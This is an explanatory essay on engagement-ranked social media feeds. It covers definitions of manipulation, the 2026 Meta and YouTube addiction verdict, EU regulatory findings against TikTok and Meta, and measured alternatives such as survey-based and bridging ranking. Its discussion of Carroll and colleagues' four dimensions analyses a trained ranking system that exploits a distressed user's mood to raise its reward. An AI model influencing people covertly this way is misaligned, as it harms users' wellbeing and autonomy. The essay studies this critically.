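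In a hypothetical case, a company trains its ranking system to maximise watch time. A user who has just lost a job lingers on distressing clips, so the system shows more of them. The user's viewing rises from 40 minutes a day to 60, and they feel worse. Nobody at the company decided to show this person distressing clips or knows that it is happening.

### Manipulation as hidden, intended influence

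In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily notice it by trying to work out what was affecting them.

Susser and colleagues treat manipulation as hidden influence. This separates it from persuasion, which offers reasons, and from coercion, which removes acceptable options, because both are usually done openly. On this account, a nutrition label isn't manipulative, because people can see it and it helps them think. Putting healthier food at eye level plausibly is manipulative, because it works through a bias that diners don't notice, though the benefit may justify it. Susser and colleagues think the deepest harm is to autonomy, since manipulated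 people act for reasons they can't recognise.

With the distressing clips, the feed takes advantage of a weakness, and the user may not realise that it is responding to their low mood. But no one intended to exploit that mood, so the feed does not meet this definition. It would if engineers had secretly written a rule to keep unhappy people watching.

*Autonomy and online manipulation* argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers need to test whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy instead of assuming that it does.

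### Manipulation as indifference

In *(Online) Manipulation*, the philosopher Klenk argues that manipulation need not be hidden. One of his examples is Marianne, a moderate Republican who knows that radical accounts on Twitter are trying to provoke her and believes that the algorithm favours emotional posts. She still comes to resent the left. Klenk thinks the accounts have manipulated her even though she saw what they were doing.

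He also objects that if influence stops being manipulation once its target sees through it, then whether someone is a manipulator depends on how alert the victim is. Governments might then prefer to educate users, which is politically easier than restraining companies.

In Klenk's definition, manipulators aim to make someone do, think or feel something, and don't care whether their method reveals any reasons the person has for doing so. A doctor who would say anything to get a patient to take a drug is therefore manipulating the patient, even if everything the doctor says is true, whereas a doctor who explains the drug's benefits so that the patient understands them is persuading.

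That definition still requires someone with an aim. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, replaces the aim with a function, meaning the effect that explains why the influence takes the form it does. His example is YouTube's "watch next" system, which selects videos to achieve a goal, whether or not they reveal any reason to watch them. On this account, the system in the illustrative case would be manipulative from the first day, whatever its designers intended.

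The trouble with this account is its breadth. When the same system shows birdwatching videos to someone who loves birds, it still picks them by predicted watch time, without regard to the viewer's reasons. Klenk accepts that manipulation is often permissible, for example when parents deal with small children, and he lists the risk of an overly broad category as an open problem. On his view, calling a feed manipulative doesn't establish that the company did anything wrong. A critic would still have to show what was wrong with the influence.

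### Four dimensions instead of one definition

Carroll and colleagues (2023) describe four dimensions that a definition of manipulation by AI systems could use. The table applies them to the distressing clips.

| Dimension | Question | The distressing clips |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Does the behaviour increase the reward in training? | Yes, because watch time rises |
| Intent | Does the system behave as if it were planning how to raise its reward? | Doubtful if it predicts only the next response |
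| Covertness | Is the user unaware of how the system is influencing them? | Probably |
| Harm | Is the user worse off than they would otherwise have been? | Probably, but this depends on the comparison |

"Intent" here means the system's intent, not its designers'. Under one proposed test, a system has intent if it had alternatives, could foresee the result and benefited from it. A system that optimises for long-term results could pass this test more easily than one that optimises for immediate results, but outsiders would need access to its inner workings to check. If manipulation is defined without intent, however, a system could count as a manipulator for showing someone a single distressing clip while exploring at random.

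Covertness is also hard to measure. Users may be wrong about how a feed works, and asking them whether it changed their behaviour can prompt them to say yes. Harm, like changes in taste, is hard to judge because it is unclear which baseline to compare against.

Carroll and colleagues don't set a threshold for each dimension, so their account doesn't settle whether the case is manipulation, though it does show which facts are in dispute. They also insist that designers remain responsible for the safety of their systems, however unpredictable those become. The philosopher Marcia Baron, whom they cite, takes a middle position, in which a manipulator needs only an aim and recklessness about how to achieve it. A company could meet that description even if its software doesn't.

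### When a company learns of the effect

Suppose an analyst at the company finds that people who linger on distressing clips watch for longer and feel worse. A test shows that limiting such clips would help these users but reduce total watch time by 0.5%, and the managers decide to change nothing. The effect was accidental at first, but it now continues because of their decision. The managers might say that they want only the watch time and merely foresee the distress. A factory owner who knows that waste from making paint is poisoning a river could likewise claim to want only the paint, but would still be responsible for the pollution.

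Facebook faced choices of this kind when it weakened its "bad for the world" model and when Zuckerberg set conditions on a further cut to "downstream MSI". In both cases the company knew of a likely harm and weighed it against engagement.

There is also evidence that companies set out to capture users' time. TikTok's leaked guide listed time spent as one of two measures behind its main goal. Klenk quotes Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, who said in 2017 that the question behind its design was how to "consume as much of your time and conscious attention as possible". Parker was president in the company's earliest years, so his remark is weak evidence about how Facebook later ranked its feed.

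It is harder to show that a company knew its product caused harm than to show that it set a goal for time spent. US states accused Meta of concealing internal research on harms to children. Meta disputes how its critics interpret such research, including the 2020 deactivation study that court filings made public. A company may also know that unhappy teenagers use its app more without knowing whether the app made them unhappy.

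If companies were responsible only for harms they knew about, they would have a reason not to look for them. The law can avoid this by requiring companies to take reasonable care or to investigate. It already treats intent differently from one field to another. Carroll and colleagues note that financial market manipulation must be intentional to be illegal in the United States, but not in the United Kingdom.

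### The Los Angeles verdict

The first trial over whether social media had harmed an individual user ended in Los Angeles on 25 March 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman identified as K.G.M., said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. Snap and TikTok settled before the trial, leaving Meta and Google's YouTube as defendants.

The jury found that both companies were negligent and had failed to warn of dangers. According to Good Morning America, ten of the twelve jurors sided with the plaintiff on every question. California requires nine in a civil case. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and held Meta responsible for 70% of it and YouTube for 30%. It then added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube, as Daily Journal's *Punitive damages awarded after Meta, YouTube negligence verdict*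 (2026) reports. In total, Meta owes $4.2 million and Google $1.8 million unless they win on appeal.

Negligence doesn't require intent to harm. The punitive damages were based on a further finding of "malice, oppression, or fraud", according to Fox Business' *Jury finds Meta, Google liable in landmark social media addiction trial*. Under California's Civil Code, malice can consist of despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety, so the jury could make this finding without thinking that the companies wanted to hurt anyone. The finding is closer to Baron's recklessness than to the intention that Susser and colleagues require.

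The Washington Examiner's *Jury finds Meta and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction case* reports that Zuckerberg and Mosseri testified and defended their platforms' safeguards for young users. After the verdict, Meta said that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". Google's spokesman said the case misunderstood YouTube, which he called a streaming platform, not a social media site, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026).

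The verdict provides little information about ranking. The plaintiff's lawyers concentrated on features such as endless scrolling and autoplay because US law protects companies from many claims about content that users post, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). In early June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Both companies have appealed.

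### Later cases in the United States

Only one jury has decided an individual's claim of this kind. The next plaintiff due for trial settled with three companies and dropped his claims against Meta, according to The Standard's *What's the latest in US trials*. Another plaintiff dropped her remaining claims after settling with TikTok, the same article reports. Jury selection for a trial involving two teenagers began in late October. Meta settled with the second of them within days, and Snap, the last defendant, settled on 2 November, according to *Snapchat settles with two teens during trial* (2026).

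The first school district chosen for trial, in rural Kentucky, also settled, for $27 million. Young people and their families have filed more than 3,300 lawsuits in California's state courts, and over 1,000 school districts across the country have sued. In August, Meta reached settlements worth up to $18 billion over ten years with nearly every state. Of that, $5 billion depends on YouTube, TikTok and Snap making similar agreements.

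These settlements may change how the apps work for teenagers, but they don't show that the claims were true. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because trials are expensive and embarrassing. Meta also lost a case in New Mexico over its failure to protect young users from sexual exploitation, and a jury and judge ordered it to pay more than $940 million. Meta says it will appeal.

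### The European cases

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, so regulators don't have to prove that a company meant to cause harm. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the law makes platforms "responsible for the effects they can have on their users" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

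In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design broke this law. It objected to endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and the "highly personalised" recommender. It also accused TikTok of disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long children spent on the app at night and how often people opened it (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". The Commission made a similar preliminary finding about Facebook and Instagram in July, which Meta disputes.

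A second finding against TikTok, on 6 November, concerns the ranking itself. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the European Commission objects that the more someone interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, even if the content is about sadness, isolation or body image. This is close to the illustrative case. According to AFP's *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026), the Commission suggested that TikTok could rely more on what users say they want and stop using viewing time as a signal. A senior official acknowledged that the case was aimed at the engagement-based business model.

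Of these cases, the November one comes closest to challenging engagement as the target, because a feed that ignored viewing time would have to rank by something else. A feed could drop endless scrolling or notifications and still rank by watch time. TikTok replied that the Commission had made "fundamentally inaccurate" statements and that users have direct control over what they see, according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*.

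All three findings are preliminary. The companies can answer them or offer changes, and the Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover if it confirms a breach. In September a spokesman said neither Meta nor TikTok had offered enough to close the cases, according to Eunews (2026). DPA's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content* reports that the addictive-design case against Meta was still open around the start of December.

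### Whether the AI Act covers feeds

The EU's AI Act also deals with manipulation by name. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique has "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting" people's behaviour. The technique must also appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

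The Act's definition of an AI system includes software that infers how to produce recommendations, so a trained ranking system can fall under it. The word "effect" means a company can't clear itself just by showing that it had a different objective. The word "purposefully" makes the Act harder to apply, because it is unclear who has the purpose when training produces a technique that no engineer chose. The Act's preamble clarifies this a little by stating that a company need not intend the significant harm.

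A neighbouring ban may suit the illustrative case better. It covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again with the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour, and it doesn't contain the word "purposefully". A regulator could argue that a feed exploits a child's age, or perhaps a user's unemployment, but would still have to prove a material distortion and significant harm. An extra 20 minutes of viewing might not be enough. The DSA is easier to use against feeds because it lets the Commission act on a badly assessed risk without proving what happened to any particular person.

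### Free speech and immunity

American companies can argue that ordering a feed is an editorial decision, like choosing a newspaper's front page. Editors also pick stories that sell, and few people would want a government to choose the stories instead. The argument has force for the distressing clips, because a rule against promoting them would reduce the audience for many lawful clips, including some in which people describe their own depression.

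In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court wrote that a platform engages in protected expression when it selects and orders posts according to its own content standards. The court did not address feeds that "respond solely to how users act online", so it left open how far the protection covers ranking by predicted engagement. Real feeds combine this kind of ranking with rules against spam, gore or misinformation.

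The editorial argument is hard to combine with the other main defence, Section 230's immunity for users' posts. If a recommendation is the company's own expression, it is harder to describe as someone else's content. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, used this reasoning in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a case about a ten-year-old who died after the app recommended a video of a choking challenge. The Ninth Circuit took the opposite view of recommendations when it rejected the Rohingya refugees' claims.

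The Los Angeles plaintiff avoided part of this problem by suing over design rather than content, but the companies kept objecting during the trial that her lawyers were straying into content. The distinction is hard to maintain because endless scrolling keeps people only if they want to see what they are scrolling through. The companies can raise the issue again on appeal.

### Causation and users' choices

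Meta makes a serious point about the complexity of mental health. The average effects in experiments are small, and a troubled teenager may have problems at home or at school that would exist without any app. But the Los Angeles jury had to decide whether the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in the harm, not whether social media was the only cause, and a harm can have several substantial factors. Its finding concerns one woman, so it does not show that the apps harm most users, and it is consistent with an average effect near zero.

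Companies also point out that people choose to open an app and can change what they see. Attributing every long session to an algorithm would be condescending to people who enjoy their feeds. Carroll and colleagues likewise say that someone who knows about an influence and meaningfully agrees to it has been persuaded, not manipulated. For example, they say a person could ask a recommender to get them more interested in mathematics.

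The strength of this defence depends on whether users' choices have any effect. The Commission found that TikTok's time-management tools were easy to dismiss, that parental controls took time and skill to set up, and that pressing "not interested" might not be enough to change the feed. If that is right, the user in the illustrative case could ask for fewer distressing clips and keep getting them, and the company would have little basis for treating continued watching as consent.

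## Alternative ranking targets and their measured trade-offs

Alternatives to engagement-based ranking rarely drop engagement altogether. Most keep the engagement predictions and add new terms to the formula:

score = engagement + a × satisfaction + b × quality + c × bridging

Satisfaction is the predicted chance that the user would rate the post well in a survey. Quality is a rating of the post that is the same for every viewer. Bridging measures how much people on opposing sides approve of the post. The company sets the weights a, b and c.

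Suppose video A has an engagement score of 0.50 and a 30% chance of a good rating, while video B has 0.40 and 60%. If a is 0.2 and the other new weights are zero, A scores 0.56 and B scores 0.52. The survey term changes their order only when a exceeds a third, and the company then gives up some predicted engagement by ranking B first.

### Predicting survey answers

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) explains how the company uses surveys to rank short videos. Each day, Meta asks viewers in randomly chosen sessions to rate how well a video matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. It gets thousands of answers a day, far too few to cover every user and video.

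The main ranking model can predict how any user will engage with any video. A second, much smaller model takes those predictions, along with some facts about the user and the video, and learns how these inputs relate to the survey answers. For example, it might learn that people tend to give low ratings to videos they would finish but never share. It can then predict ratings for people who have never answered a survey.

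Meta also weights the answers, because some kinds of people respond more than others. If young adults make up 20% of viewers but only 10% of respondents, their answers can get double weight. Weighting can't correct for differences the company doesn't measure, such as annoyed viewers of every age skipping the question.

The model correctly classified 71.5% of answers as a good or poor match, compared with 59.5% for Meta's previous rule of thumb. When it predicted a good match, viewers agreed 63.2% of the time. Meta gives videos with a high predicted match only a modest boost.

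In A/B tests with over 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta also reports better retention (more people kept using the app), but doesn't publish the size of the gain. These results show that adding a survey term doesn't have to reduce engagement. But the survey measures interest, which is close to what engagement already measures, and a video can match someone's interests and still keep them up too late.

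Meta researchers developed a survey question that is even closer to the company's own goals, about whether users intend to return to the platform for similar content (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025, *Retentive Relevance*). Cunningham (2023), in *Ranking by engagement*, argues that companies care most about long-run retention and would give up substantial engagement to get it. A survey that predicts retention serves that goal, but it doesn't measure whether returning is good for the user.

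### Where survey models fail

One platform reported a correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which means the predictions accounted for only about 4% of the variation. Cunningham and colleagues add that the same model can work better for some users or topics than others. For example, it may predict answers about cats better than answers about politics. A platform may then need more answers about politics, where errors could matter most.

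Survey wording also changes the results. People answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make people angry. On five-point scales, most people choose 4 or 5, so YouTube has used a scale that runs from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

Random surveys are harder to game than buttons such as "report" and "block", because a group of activists can't choose when the platform will survey them. Anyone can press the buttons at any time, and some people do so to hurt opponents. Platforms respond by limiting how much these signals count or by giving less weight to users they don't trust.

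Surveys and buttons can still provide information that engagement doesn't. Meta found that people sometimes like a post and then ask to see fewer like it. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by how it predicted users would answer a "worth your time" question, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

### Quality ratings

A quality rating can come from paid reviewers, a model trained on their judgements, or a fixed rule. LinkedIn, for instance, predicts whether a post shares knowledge or advice. Search Engine Land's *Pinterest shares algorithm insights as it shifts focus to non-engagement signals* reports that Pinterest combines such ratings with user surveys. Pinterest's chief executive, Bill Ready, has warned that careless ranking can show users the "car crash we can't look away from", according to Social Media Today.

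The measured effect of these ratings on engagement depends on when a company measures it. In Facebook's long test without some quality safeguards, people at first saw only about 0.4% more posts, and this gain later reversed. The safeguards against clickbait and pages built to show advertisements made the most difference.

Staff from several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that many quality ratings improve long-term retention. The public evidence for this is a handful of company tests. Some of the results were leaked, but companies chose which others to publish. The benefit depends on the rating. A clickbait filter removes posts that disappoint almost everyone, while a rating of political "quality" is more likely to reflect the reviewers' views.

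### How bridging works

Bridging ranks posts higher when people on different sides approve of them. Suppose 80% of left-wing and 20% of right-wing readers would approve of post A, while 45% of each group would approve of post B. Ranking by average approval puts A first, with 50% to B's 45%. A bridging formula might instead rank each post by its lower figure, 20% for A and 45% for B, which puts B first.

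X uses bridging in Community Notes, where users write corrections to posts and the system favours notes that people who usually disagree both rate as helpful. Facebook found in 2020 that comments with engagement from a politically mixed audience tended to be higher quality. Neither example shows how bridging would affect a whole feed, where posts also have to entertain people.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

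The largest test of such alternatives is *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, by Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026). From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension changed what 9,386 Americans saw on Facebook, X and Reddit. The researchers assigned 2,729 people to a control group with the platforms' usual rankings, and the rest to one of five alternatives:

- *Bridging up* raised posts and comments that software rated highly for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
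- *Bridging up, toxic down* also lowered those with insults, threats or moral outrage.
- *Challenging stereotypes* replaced political posts with surprising ones, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democrat.
- *Diverse approval* replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value.
- *Add news* inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets with a range of political leanings.

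The researchers chose the first two rankings themselves, and the other three won a competition. The table shows each ranking's effects, with a dagger marking those statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Ranking | Affective polarization (SD) | Reported experiences (SD) | Facebook (min/day) | X (min/day) | Reddit (min/day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridging up | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
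| Bridging up, toxic down | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† |
| Challenging stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 |
| Diverse approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 |
| Add news | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five, as reported | −0.027† | −0.038† | −0.37† | +0.32† | −0.20† |

Affective polarization fell by about 0.03 SD. On a 100-point scale, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 points, from an average of about 40. Stray and colleagues compare this to reversing two and a half years of the long-term rise in polarization. The change in the gap alone was not significant at the 5% level, although the change in the broader index was. People seemed to become slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own.

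People reported slightly worse experiences on an index covering whether they had learned something useful, made a meaningful connection, or seen something upsetting or bad for the world. Most of the decline came from *add news* and *challenging stereotypes*, perhaps because news is often unpleasant. Well-being did not change, and neither did knowledge of the news, even among people who were shown more of it. Trust in other people rose slightly.

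### How far the results can be trusted

As planned, the researchers pooled the results for the five rankings, which made small effects easier to detect. The pooled result suggests that some changes of this kind can reduce polarization, but it doesn't identify the best one. Only two rankings had a significant effect on their own, and the experiment was too small to show that they worked better than the others.

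The pooled figures for time also seem to describe only the two bridging rankings. They are almost identical to the paper's separate estimate for those two combined, even though *diverse approval* had the opposite effect on X. This is probably because the statistical method compares people on the same date who are equally far into the experiment, and the control group started at the same time as the bridging rankings. The other three rankings started about a month later, which would leave them without a matching control group. A simple average of the five separate estimates gives smaller changes of −0.29 minutes on Facebook, −0.12 on Reddit and +0.13 on X.

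Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and qualified for the analysis, and 3,739 completed the final survey. Dropout was similar in every group, so it probably did not cause the differences between them. But people who keep a researcher's extension for months may respond differently from other users.

The extension worked only on computers, where participants spent about 8.5 minutes a day on the three platforms. About half said they used social media for more than 90 minutes a day, so most of their use was probably on phones with unchanged feeds. This may have weakened the effect on polarization. Participants who spent less time on Facebook's website could also have made up for it on the app without the researchers knowing.

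The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* predicts larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranking, because the ranking would also apply on phones and give people a reason to write less divisive posts. This is plausible, but people could learn to imitate the qualities the software rewards. The researchers had already dropped a measure of "nuance" because it mostly detected long comments.

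### Was engagement sacrificed?

The paper's full title describes less polarization "without Sacrificing Engagement". This is fair for X, where use rose under four of the five rankings, but not for Facebook. The reported changes amount to about 7% less time on Facebook, 11% less on Reddit and 11% more on X. Across all three, use fell by 0.19 minutes a day, or about 2%, which was not significant at the 5% level. Stafford also observes in *Another algorithm is possible* that engagement fell on two of the three platforms.

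Researchers can reasonably combine results across platforms, but a gain on X would not reassure Facebook's managers, whose own tests can detect changes far smaller than 7%. A more accurate summary is that some rankings reduced polarization a little, with trade-offs that varied by platform. The rise on X shows that a company's existing ranking isn't always the best for keeping people on its platform.

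The experiment's bridging rankings also reordered the first batch of posts, up to 50 on X, which the platforms had already selected partly by predicted engagement. A platform that gave bridging a large weight from the start could see larger effects on both polarization and use.

### Consensus and accuracy

Agreement is not always a good target, because people can agree on something false. In a 2023 experiment, Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen compared bridging with a ranking meant to make beliefs more accurate (*Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, 2024).

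First, about 500 Americans voted on 72 short posts about six topics. Three topics were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity. The other three were forecasts, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record. About 1,000 other people then gave their views, saw three posts on each topic and gave their views again. The researchers chose the posts in one of five ways:

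| Ranking | Posts shown |
|---|---|
| Random | Any three |
| Engagement | The most upvotes and downvotes combined |
| Personalised engagement | The most upvotes from the reader's own political side |
| Bridging | The most even balance of liberal and conservative upvotes |
| Accuracy-based | The most upvotes from the other side plus "passes" from the reader's own |

The accuracy-based ranking, which the researchers call "intelligence-based", aims to show people good arguments that their own side neglects.

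To compare the rankings, Burton and colleagues repeatedly drew groups of 100 participants and calculated how often a group with one ranking did better than a group with another. A result of 50% would mean no difference. Bridging produced more consensus than personalised engagement 65% of the time, but more than random selection only 35% of the time. A possible weakness of bridging is that its formula would rank a post with five upvotes from each side above one with 100 from one side and 80 from the other.

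The accuracy-based ranking improved the group's average forecast more than personalised engagement did in 60% of comparisons, but it beat ordinary engagement ranking in only 17%. Participants found the posts in the ordinary engagement feed the least civil and the most emotional. Personalised engagement led to the least consensus and the least accurate beliefs, even though people rated its posts as the most insightful. The problem in this experiment was therefore showing people what their own side liked, rather than using engagement to rank posts.

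Three forecasts are too few to show which ranking makes people more accurate in general, and the effects varied widely by topic. Participants also saw only three posts at a time and answered immediately afterwards. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) describes the work as a first step and says neither alternative was better in every situation.

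### The right to switch ranking off

Governments can also let users avoid the ranking target without changing it. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one feed that doesn't use a profile of the user, as the Cypriot newspaper Politis explains in *Αυστραλία: Social χωρίς αλγόριθμο* ("Australia: social media without an algorithm"). Platforms have made this option hard to find, according to analysts cited in The Straits Times' *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out*.

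Australia's government published a draft law on 8 September 2026 that would require platforms to notify new and existing users and offer them a choice of default feed (Prime Minister of Australia, *My feed, My Way*, 2026). People who opted out would see posts from friends and accounts they follow. Companies that broke the law could be fined up to A$109 million. The government planned to put the bill to parliament by the end of the year.

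Digi, an Australian industry group, supports meaningful choice but argues that personalisation makes services more useful. The White House has objected to fines on American companies, according to PetaPixel's *Australia Plans New Law to Let Users Switch Off Social Media Algorithms* (2026).

Few people may turn off personalised ranking even when they can. eNCA's *Amusing or addictive?* (2026) reports that only about 20% of more than 6,000 people surveyed across six countries in 2025 said they would turn off personalised recommendations. Research on Twitter in 2022 put the share of users who had left the ranked feed at between 1% and 10%. Low use of the option doesn't prove that people are satisfied with ranked feeds, because many never change any setting. When Meta let people hide like counts on posts, 0.72% did so, but when it hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden.

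A prompt could therefore make a large difference, and one platform increased the use of a control tenfold by making it more prominent. But opting out may not give people a better feed. Chronological feeds on Facebook contained more posts from untrustworthy sources, and turning off X's ranking did not change people's political views. A feed of followed accounts could still rank their posts by predicted engagement, unless the law forbids it.

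Simple controls can help even people who never use them. In 2022, Facebook trained a model on signals such as clicks on the "X" in the corner of a post and used it in ranking. Users became 3.3% more likely to say posts were worth their time, and inflammatory viral content fell by 8 to 10%. Language models might eventually let people describe the feed they want in a sentence, but platform staff doubted that many would do so, since so few use simpler controls.

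### Who chooses the values

A feed that rewards compassion or cross-party approval instead of engagement still influences people, and someone has to decide what counts as either. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the researchers gave six "bridging" qualities equal weight. They also drew a quarter of the added news from left-leaning outlets, half from moderate ones and a quarter from right-leaning ones. Another team might have chosen different weights or proportions, and a government could use the same methods to favour posts that support its policies.

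This objection is strongest when users don't know the aim. In the challenge's recruitment survey, researchers told people that they would make small changes to their feeds and were trying to improve their experience. They did not mention making people less hostile to the other party. Leaving this out may be justified in an experiment, where telling people the aim could change their answers. But if a company adopted a ranking because it reduced hostility and didn't tell its users, this could count as manipulation under the working definition, however good the cause.

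Surveys don't fully solve this problem, because companies also choose the questions. Former employees say Facebook chose its "good for the world" question partly because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can look for an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial change.

Stray and colleagues reply that they want to make conflict more constructive, not to eliminate it. They can also point out that engagement ranking already steers people, and nobody voted for that either. This is a good answer to anyone who treats engagement as neutral, but it doesn't establish who should choose the ranking target that replaces it.

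Letting each user choose would give no single institution that power. Members of the challenge's team are building tools that will let people on Bluesky and related apps create and use their own feeds. But people may not choose what is best for everyone else. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by what users said they wanted, the feeds contained fewer tweets from the other political side. A platform that wants less hostility between groups may therefore have to override some of its users' choices, and should at least tell them when it does.
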